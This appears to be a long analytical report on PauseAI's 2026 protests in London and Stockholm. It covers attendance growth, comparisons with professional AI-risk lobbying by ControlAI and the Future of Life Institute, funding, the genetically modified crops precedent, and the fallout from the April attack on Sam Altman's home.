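The chapter made PauseAI's usual demand for a pause and encouraged visitors to its website to email members of parliament. The day before, Syre had published *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (2026), an opinion piece by Göran Hådén of the Swedish chapter. Swedish parties usually compete in two blocs, and Hådén argued that the risks of AI were serious enough for them to work together. This was a sensible approach for a small group facing a new government, because a policy backed by only one bloc may not survive the next election, and a pause would have to last much longer than that.

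Paula Lagos, one of the organisers, was interviewed at 19 by the working-life magazine Arbetsvärlden in *Paula, 19, ordnar demonstration mot AI* (2026). She talked about jobs as well as the need to slow down the most advanced AI. She expected AI to affect every industry and to change work so much that nobody can picture the result.

No government reply has turned up, though ministers had little time to give one. The demonstration had no apparent connection to the AI Act. The Act's ban on apps that make fake nude images had started to apply three days earlier, but the Swedish chapter was addressing politicians in Stockholm about a danger that the ban does not reduce.

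Several hundred people is a large turnout for PauseAI outside London, though very small for a demonstration in Stockholm. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Titusener i klimademonstrasjon i Stockholm* reports that about 50,000 people joined a climate demonstration there in August, shortly before the election. But 280 organisations took part, an average of about 180 people each, so PauseAI's Swedish chapter did well by that rough standard.

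### Two marches along the same route

On the day of the Stockholm demonstration, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion held their second March Against the Machines in London. It went from the BBC to Downing Street, the route PauseAI had taken two weeks earlier.

Hundreds of people marched behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, carrying placards with slogans such as "Stop AI before it stops us". Mills reports that they wanted the state to control the expansion of AI and data centres, and that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. In a Telugu report, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, Kumar (2026) says the marchers were worried about losing jobs and about growing inequality. Huck had already reported in October that Microsoft was offering buyouts to 60,000 employees and that Barclays was cutting 5,000 posts.

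Neither group seems to have explained publicly why they marched separately after working together in February. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* gives some clues. It lists copyright theft, surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage as harms, and says they fall especially on women, trans people and ethnic minorities. It calls for regulation and democratic oversight but does not mention extinction or a pause. People who signed up could choose a bloc to march in, such as climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ or trade union.

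PauseAI UK, by contrast, tries to stay strictly non-partisan by campaigning on a single issue, and it values members who have never been politically active. An event made up of blocs from the political left could put some of them off, much as generic hostility to big companies annoyed one first-time protester in February. Transformer reported that Maxime Fournes told the February crowd, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." By December, Pull the Plug's invitation no longer included even a call to slow down.

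The most likely reason, though, is that PauseAI no longer needed a partner. In February the two groups had to march together to draw a crowd that the national press would notice. After September PauseAI had tens of thousands of new names on its list and could draw a large crowd by itself, with its own demand on every banner. Pull the Plug also had a reason to choose its own date, because it wanted to hold a discussion of its citizens' assembly after the march.

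There is no sign of a quarrel between Pull The Plug and PauseAI. Pull The Plug invited "any and all organisations" to join its march and offered pay-what-you-can buses, so PauseAI's supporters were free to come, and some may have done so.

The drawback of separate marches was that politicians saw a crowd of 1,000 and then one of hundreds instead of a single larger one. But separate marches also made it easier to tell which of the two groups could bring more people, which had been unclear in February. By the autumn, PauseAI could apparently bring more.

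### Paris, Brussels, Berlin and The Hague

PauseAI's French chapter announced a march on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one. No report, photograph or head count from the day has turned up. The march may have taken place with little press coverage, or the organisers may have called it off.

There is also no record of a PauseAI demonstration in Brussels, Berlin or The Hague between August and December. This is surprising for Brussels, where the group had a new Belgian chapter, von der Leyen was inviting AI companies to talks, and MEPs were debating the global governance of AI in October. In the Netherlands, the one large protest against AI that autumn was the break-in at Microsoft's data centre site in Amsterdam. Small local actions are easy to miss, but the autumn's growth seems to have been mostly in Britain and Sweden.

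### Does attendance double every seven months?

In spring 2026 Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. Attendance grew faster than that between two of the protests, from 60 people on 30 June 2025 to 300 on 28 February 2026. This fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 5) in 8 months, or one every 3.4 months.

| First protest | Second protest | Months between | Growth | Doubling time |
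|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (May 2024) | 20 (February 2025) | 8.9 | None | None |
| 20 (February 2025) | 60 (June 2025) | 4.6 | 3 times | 2.9 months |
| 60 (June 2025) | 300 (February 2026) | 8.0 | 5 times | 3.4 months |
| 300 (February 2026) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 8.7 | 3.3 times | 5.0 months |
| 20 (May 2024) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 30.3 | 50 times | 5.4 months |

On these figures, Miller's estimate was too cautious. Doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced about 710 marchers on 21 November. He had also hoped to organise a London protest at least twice the size of February's within about six months. The march took a bit longer to happen, but it was more than three times the size of February's.

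The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. The movement appears to have stopped growing if measured from May 2024 to February 2025, but its growth looks explosive if measured from February 2025 onward. The counts are also uncertain. If the February 2026 crowd was 200 or 400 rather than 300, the doubling time to November is 3.8 or 6.6 months instead of 5.

The February figure of 300 is harder to compare with the attendance at PauseAI's own marches in June 2025 and November 2026, because PauseAI's press release counted everyone at the joint march, including Pull the Plug's supporters. If PauseAI brought half of the 300, its attendance doubled every 6 months up to February and every 3.2 months afterwards, so growth sped up. If all 300 are counted, growth slowed. The growth rate stayed the same if PauseAI brought about 230 people. Miller thinks 150 is too low because many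 marchers had come for both groups, so the true figure could be above or below 230.

Michaël Trazzi, who made the documentary on the Californian AI bill that PauseAI showed in Parliament, questioned the claim when Miller published it. Trazzi supports the group and hoped it would get funding, but doubted that such uneven data showed a steady exponential trend. Miller called the comments "basically valid". He said he had not meant anyone to take the specific figure of seven months seriously, only to show that protests were growing at an accelerating rate. He accepted that the joint march might overstate the trend, but said sign-ups for PauseAI alone had followed a similar one.

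That is a fair defence of the claim that the protests have grown. The claim of acceleration is weaker, for the reasons above.

Trazzi also objected that the trend would fall far short of what Miller had imagined, a march of a million people in Westminster that would oblige the prime minister to open negotiations on a pause. Trazzi calculated that if attendance doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 10,000 by early 2029, a hundred times too few. The scenario therefore depended on a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to frighten the public but not to kill everyone. He gave a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, 10% that a warning shot would happen and 10% that the government would then respond as Miller hoped, or 0.5% for all three.

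Miller replied that the last two events are not independent, since a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He put the chance of a warning shot at about 30% and described the chance of a government response as "fairly high". If that means 50%, the total rises to 7.5%. Miller is right that Trazzi's last number should have been the chance of a response given that the disaster had happened, though both men were guessing at every number.

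The summer of 2026 was a mild test of their disagreement. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The public responded, though more to Coxon's resignation than to the attack, if Miller's account of the new sign-ups is right. "Tens of thousands" of new supporters means at least 20,000, so at most about one in twenty of them can have marched in November. The British government expressed concern but did not open negotiations. Miller had in mind a disaster that killed people, which might have a very different effect.

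Attendance also seems to rise in jumps rather than along a smooth curve. Miller described both patterns to Foot, saying that the group had grown "pretty steadily" for three years from a first protest of two people, but also that everything had changed in a week. His theory fits the jumps better. He thinks each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that better AI pushes more people past that point. A shocking event could push many past it at once, and growth might then stall until the next one. If attendance doubled every five months, PauseAI UK would have its million marchers in early 2031, but the figures so far can't establish that the pace will last.

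Trazzi also asked how large the protests would have been without PauseAI. Miller pointed out that London has had bigger AI protests than any other city since 2023, but admitted there could be many other reasons for this. The march of 5 December suggests that at least some people would have protested without PauseAI.

### Compared with the copyright protests of 2019

Europeans have turned out in far larger numbers over other technology laws. On 23 March 2019, more than 170,000 people protested against the EU's copyright directive, which made platforms such as YouTube responsible for copyrighted material their users upload. Opponents feared that the platforms would install automatic filters that would block lawful videos. *Protests against Copyright Directive* (Reuter, 2019) gives the figures by city. The two London marches and the Stockholm demonstration of autumn 2026 together drew fewer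 than 3,000 people.

Nearly all of the 2019 copyright protesters were in Germany. Police counted 40,000 in Munich, and organisers claimed about as many in Berlin. Crowds elsewhere were often small, with about 250 people in Amsterdam, 70 in Stockholm and 20 in Brussels. PauseAI's Stockholm demonstration was perhaps ten times as large as the city's copyright protest. The group's main gap is in Germany, where people have marched about the internet in large numbers but no PauseAI protest is known from autumn 2026.

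Reuter's list also shows how much organisers can exaggerate. In Cologne they counted 15,000 people and the police counted 8,000. At another protest in Bremen on the same day, organisers counted 3,500 and the police 700. PauseAI's count of 1,000 may be too high for the same reason. Overcounting would not affect the doubling time if the group overcounted by the same proportion every time.

The copyright protesters timed their protest well, three days before the European Parliament's final vote, but still lost by 348 votes to 274. In 2012, campaigners against ACTA, an international treaty on counterfeiting and piracy, brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets in midwinter, and that July the Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39. Both campaigns were asking MEPs to vote down a finished text. PauseAI has to persuade governments to write a new treaty, and it has had no such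 vote to march against.

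## Street protest and professional lobbying on AI risk

PauseAI tries to influence politicians by showing them that voters are worried. Several organisations with paid staff lobby politicians directly, holding briefings and drafting amendments, and also pay for polls and advertisements. The main ones in Europe are the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied on the AI Act, and ControlAI, which concentrates on the British Parliament. A smaller Dutch nonprofit, the Existential Risk Observatory, mostly writes newspaper articles and organises debates. All three share PauseAI's worry that AI could cause human extinction.

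### Lobbying on the AI Act

The Future of Life Institute's declared aim for the AI Act was to regulate general-purpose models, according to *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register. The European Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their intended use, which left a gap for models with many uses. A firm that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have had strict duties, while the model's maker might have had none.

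Lawmakers later gave the makers of these models duties too. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article, reports that the Future of Life Institute influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts, and that Google and Microsoft were on the losing side. Some people feared the institute was drawing attention to unlikely threats, but most thought it effective. The claim in its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) that it "helped shape important legislation" in Europe therefore seems fair, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity probably did at least as much to interest lawmakers in these models.

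In Germany the institute meets members of parliament directly and at occasional events. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists one specific proposal, a treaty on autonomous weapons, and does not mention a pause.

Lobby registers are a poor guide to how much this work costs. The institute declared no lobbying money or staff in Germany for 2025, although it named three people who lobby there. The EU's Transparency Register has not required non-commercial groups to give a budget since September 2021. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which covers another AI policy nonprofit, therefore shows no spending, but it does list the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and seven high-level meetings with the Commission.

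Companies have far more money and access. German Green MEP Daniel Freund (2026), citing a study by two lobbying watchdogs, writes that the tech sector's spending on EU lobbying has reached €73 million. That figure covers lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026) reports that companies and trade associations had 69% of the meetings with commissioners' offices in 2025, while non-governmental organisations had 16%, down from 22% in the previous Commission's term.

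### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI started writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its staff met those who agreed to a briefing, explained the risk of extinction and asked them to sign a short statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026. Ninety-three of them sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved parliaments. About half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed after it. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 staff, and only about three did this work.

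The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position. It says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, whereas ControlAI wants countries to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI UK similarly wrote a letter to Google DeepMind that never mentioned a pause.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. Some ControlAI staff founded the group that lgonza belongs to, a conflict of interest that the article discloses. The ranking also depends on whom one counts. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited MPs at the same rate, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the EU, signed up 87 in about twelve months. But MPs had argued about climate change and Europe for years,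 and many had never heard of superintelligence.

Signatures have led to some parliamentary work. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI calls these "kill switch" powers. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, July 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the campaign.

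ControlAI has had much less success with ministers. Professional lobbyists on AI risk may have passes and appointments, but in London they mostly talk to people who are not ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

The organisation also tries to reach the public. In a YouGov poll it commissioned in 2023, 74% of British respondents thought it crucial to stop AI from exceeding human capabilities, according to Campaign for AI Safety. More recently it has worked with video makers who have over 20 million subscribers combined. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have used its online tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages. That is about five messages per person, so the message count makes the campaign look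 broader than it is.

### What PauseAI costs and who runs it

PauseAI's leaders say the international group spent less than $600,000 in the three years to June 2026. The Future of Life Institute spent nearly ten times as much, $5.8 million, on marketing and communications in 2025 alone, according to its *Financial Statements*.

| Organisation | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million spent in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to others | $5.0 million payroll |
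| ControlAI | No figure found | 9–15 staff, about 3 of them briefing British politicians |
| The Future Society | None declared in the EU register | Equivalent of 2 full-time EU lobbyists |
| PauseAI Global | Under $600,000 from 2023 to June 2026 | A small paid team and volunteers |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year | A few staff and about 20 regular behind-the-scenes volunteers |

The Future of Life Institute's total covers work around the world, so it is a poor guide to spending in Europe. Its grants also make it PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The institute got 99% of its 2025 income from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation, with which it shares a director. PauseAI wants to speak for the public, but through the institute it relies heavily on this one donor.

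In June 2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. It was still holding protests in December, so it presumably found more funding.

PauseAI Global had been paying the British chapter's costs but could promise to do so only until the end of June. PauseAI UK appealed for donations when it had about three months' money left. Joseph Miller runs the chapter while studying for a doctorate at Oxford. In spring 2026, about 20 volunteers each did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month. At three hours each, that totals 60 hours, less than half of one full-time job. ControlAI's three British advisers work several times as many hours, which helps explain why they have briefed so many more politicians.

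PauseAI's legal entity is a Dutch foundation with charitable status, set up in February 2024. Its *Legal Information* names three unpaid board members: Joep Meindertsma, Michiel van den Ingh and Otto Barten. Around twenty people used to shape the group's decisions, largely on Discord. Since Maxime Fournes became chief executive in December 2025, a small paid team has run the group.

PauseAI has more than fifteen national groups, which now form a federation. They raise their own money and choose their own actions, but each must adopt the same mission, public positions and code of conduct. PauseAI Global can withdraw a group's right to use the name. The French group is the most independent, with more than a hundred paying members and its own employees.

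PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation and not part of this arrangement, although PauseAI lists it among its national chapters. When PauseAI Global asked for money in June, one reader objected that nobody could judge it without knowing how PauseAI US had behaved. A staff member promised a fuller answer later. The objection was reasonable, since most people who see the name on a banner will not know there are two organisations.

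### Shared people and separate demands

Barten also directs the Existential Risk Observatory, so he belongs to both the protest movement and a professional group. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute spoke at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament. Connor Leahy and David Krueger, two AI researchers who spoke at PauseCon in London, also testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings, which ControlAI says its work brought about.

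PauseAI leaves most treaty drafting to others, particularly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose researchers wrote the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published. Borrowing terms from the activist Bill Moyer, PauseAI's leaders say that "reformers" such as ControlAI work inside institutions, while "change agents" such as PauseAI organise the public. In practice these roles overlap. PauseAI's German volunteers have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and PauseAI has an online tool for emailing politicians that serves much the same purpose as ControlAI's.

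The two organisations disagree more about why politicians fail to act. ControlAI thinks most of them don't know about the danger. PauseAI's leaders, who cite their conversation with the MEP Saskia Bricmont, think the main problem is a lack of pressure from voters.

ControlAI's results suggest that ignorance is a large part of the problem, because half of the unconvinced politicians signed after a single conversation. But an MP gives up very little by signing. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that recruitment became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, who began introducing colleagues. It also credits constituents' emails with making the issue more prominent, though lgonza estimates that the emails directly produced only 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures.

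Briefings clearly work when politicians risk little by agreeing to the request. PauseAI's theory is about riskier requests, such as voting to stop an industry that the government is courting. No parliament has yet held a vote that would test the theory.

Protesters and lobbyists also ask for different things. In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute sought rules that let a company keep building as long as it assesses and reduces the risks, whereas PauseAI wants the company to stop. Yet the institute also called for a six-month halt in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025. It seems to choose its demands to suit the setting, which is sensible, because a committee amending a product law can add a duty for model makers but cannot negotiate a worldwide ban. Barten has proposed something in between, a treaty under which governments would halt training only if their AI safety institutes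 judged the risk of losing control too high.

PauseAI is a less flexible negotiator, because its name commits it to one demand.

### Digital-rights groups

Digital-rights groups such as the members of EDRi, a network based in Brussels, lobby on the wording of laws and have also helped bring large crowds onto the streets, as in the 2012 campaign against the ACTA treaty.

Digital rights groups are trying to prevent different harms from those that concern PauseAI and the professional safety groups. They object to things governments and companies already do, such as scanning faces in public or using software to decide who is suspected of welfare fraud. They base their case on existing rights to privacy and equal treatment, so it doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence. During the negotiations on the AI Act, they wanted a full ban on facial recognition in public places. The final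 law restricts live use by the police but allows exceptions.

One camp wants a pause on frontier AI because of superintelligence and the other wants a ban on facial recognition, and neither measure would solve the other camp's problem. The camps could still work together on enforcing the AI Act, and they already talk to some of the same politicians, such as Brando Benifei.

Digital-rights groups might oppose parts of a pause. PauseAI's enforcement plans include keeping track of chips, examining bank records and possibly restricting what researchers may publish. A group that distrusts AI companies may also distrust a government with those powers.

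### Does protest help?

The simplest argument for protest is that it shows politicians how strongly people feel. A poll may find that 60% of people support a ban, but it doesn't show how many care enough to change their vote. PauseAI's leaders cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI's marches show commitment, since people give up a Saturday for them, but they are much weaker on numbers. A politician could conclude from 1,000 marchers in a city of about nine million that hardly anybody cares.

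Another argument is that a radical group makes moderate ones look reasonable. A demand to test frontier AI may sound modest next to a demand to stop building it. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in two online experiments about the animal-rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one, but the effect came from radical tactics, such as damaging property, not from radical demands. PauseAI has a radical demand but very polite tactics, so this evidence suggests it is unlikely to help professional lobbyists much in this way.

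Critics worry that protests could damage the whole field's credibility. Professional groups need officials to take them seriously, and an official who has seen a placard about the end of humanity may be warier of a policy paper on the same subject. Protests could also alienate worried researchers inside AI companies, who have been some of the movement's most useful allies. There is little sign of this so far. Evan Hubinger was working for Anthropic when he gave his estimate of the extinction risk, more than three years after PauseAI's first protests.

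Polarisation is a more serious danger. If one party adopts the pause, its opponents may reject it for that reason alone. PauseAI UK tries to avoid this, but most of the MPs who signed its letter to Google DeepMind came from the Greens and Plaid Cymru. ControlAI seems to have done better, since Sobel's amendment had Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru backers.

PauseAI's leaders mostly accept the criticism that protest oversimplifies. They say a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies. That is probably true, but a one-word demand to pause leaves out the hardest questions, such as when the pause would end and who would enforce it.

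Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the older complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In 2025 they published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and disinformation. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good news for PauseAI, though politicians and journalists have less time than survey participants and might still neglect one subject for the other.

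The Existential Risk Observatory has also run experiments, in which people who saw media coverage of extinction risk became more supportive of a pause. The observatory wants people to be concerned, so independent researchers should repeat the work. Both sets of experiments tested media messages, and a march might affect people differently.

### The precedent of genetically modified crops

A researcher who had taken part in several AI protests studied the European movement against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s to assess whether protests could bring about an AI pause led by the United States alone within about five years. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours reading about the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians, then spent another 10 hours on research about social movements to apply the lessons to AI.

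GM crops make a useful comparison with AI because powerful companies backed them and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. Public opposition still rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and from 1999 the EU in effect stopped approving new GM crops for several years. The researcher found no protests against GM crops in that period that drew tens of thousands of people, but small, theatrical ones got plenty of press coverage.

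Events outside their control greatly helped the campaigners against GM crops. Mad cow disease had frightened Europeans about food, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made genetic engineering seem unnatural, although neither involved GM crops. Green parties in several governments also supported the campaign. The researcher thought AI protesters' main weakness in 2023 was having no such allies in power, and concluded that a pause would be difficult to win soon.

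The comparison has limits. It concerns one successful campaign, and what would have happened without the protests is unknown. The researcher was also less confident about AI than about crops. Shoppers got little from GM food and could easily buy something else, whereas many people use chatbots every day. Each European country could also refuse GM crops on its own.

That last difference matters most for PauseAI. By 2018 Europe was growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, while the United States was growing more than 70 million. The campaign had largely kept the technology out of Europe's fields but had not stopped it elsewhere. That was a victory for people who only wanted to avoid growing or eating GM food, but a similar result for AI would be a failure by PauseAI's own standards, because a superintelligence built in America could still kill Europeans.

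The study recommended alliances with artists but doubted that protesters could work with campaigners on AI ethics. PauseAI then marched with artists and with Pull the Plug in February 2026, so the study was too pessimistic about forming such a coalition. By the autumn PauseAI and Pull the Plug were marching separately, so the study may have been right that the coalition would be hard to keep together.

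### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman reports that the suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Reporters soon found that he had posted on PauseAI's Discord server.

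PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which, according to the group, explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This sounds ominous after an attack, but an activist might write the same thing before a petition. The server averages about 100 messages a day, so he wrote roughly one in every 2,000 messages over those two years.

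The statement about membership is plausible because anyone could join the server, and Elmore said the suspect had gone no further toward becoming a volunteer. But PauseAI calls the server "by far our most active community", so it can't treat the people there as complete strangers. A chapter can lose its licence, and the group can ban somebody from a chat, but neither measure would have revealed what he was allegedly planning.

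Goldman's article also covers Stop AI, an American group with a similar name. Elmore had expelled its two founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. Stop AI says Moreno-Gama once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Stop AI too condemned the attack and says it is committed to non-violence.

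Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and long-standing critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. The concern is serious because a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may think almost anything is justified. PauseAI answers that violence would wreck the cause, which is probably right but may not persuade somebody desperate who has lost faith in politics. However, Altman and other heads of AI companies have given similar warnings, so the idea would circulate without PauseAI. Keeping quiet would also carry a risk if the danger is real.

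Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought that ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment and, at the margins, push some towards violence. A peaceful group may give such people another way to act on their concerns. Neither he nor Weiss-Blatt gave figures in the article showing which effect is larger.

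The attack did PauseAI some immediate harm. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to spend part of that week answering questions about the firebomb. She said the group was being "really smeared". Two months later, PauseAI's leaders listed association with violence among the main threats to their movement and said it would be catastrophic if they did not respond quickly.

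Lasting damage is harder to find, at least in Europe. Berger was making ControlAI's case in Westminster that July, and PauseAI UK grew quickly in September. However, the rush of sign-ups after Jacob Coxon's resignation could easily have hidden a smaller loss of support after April.
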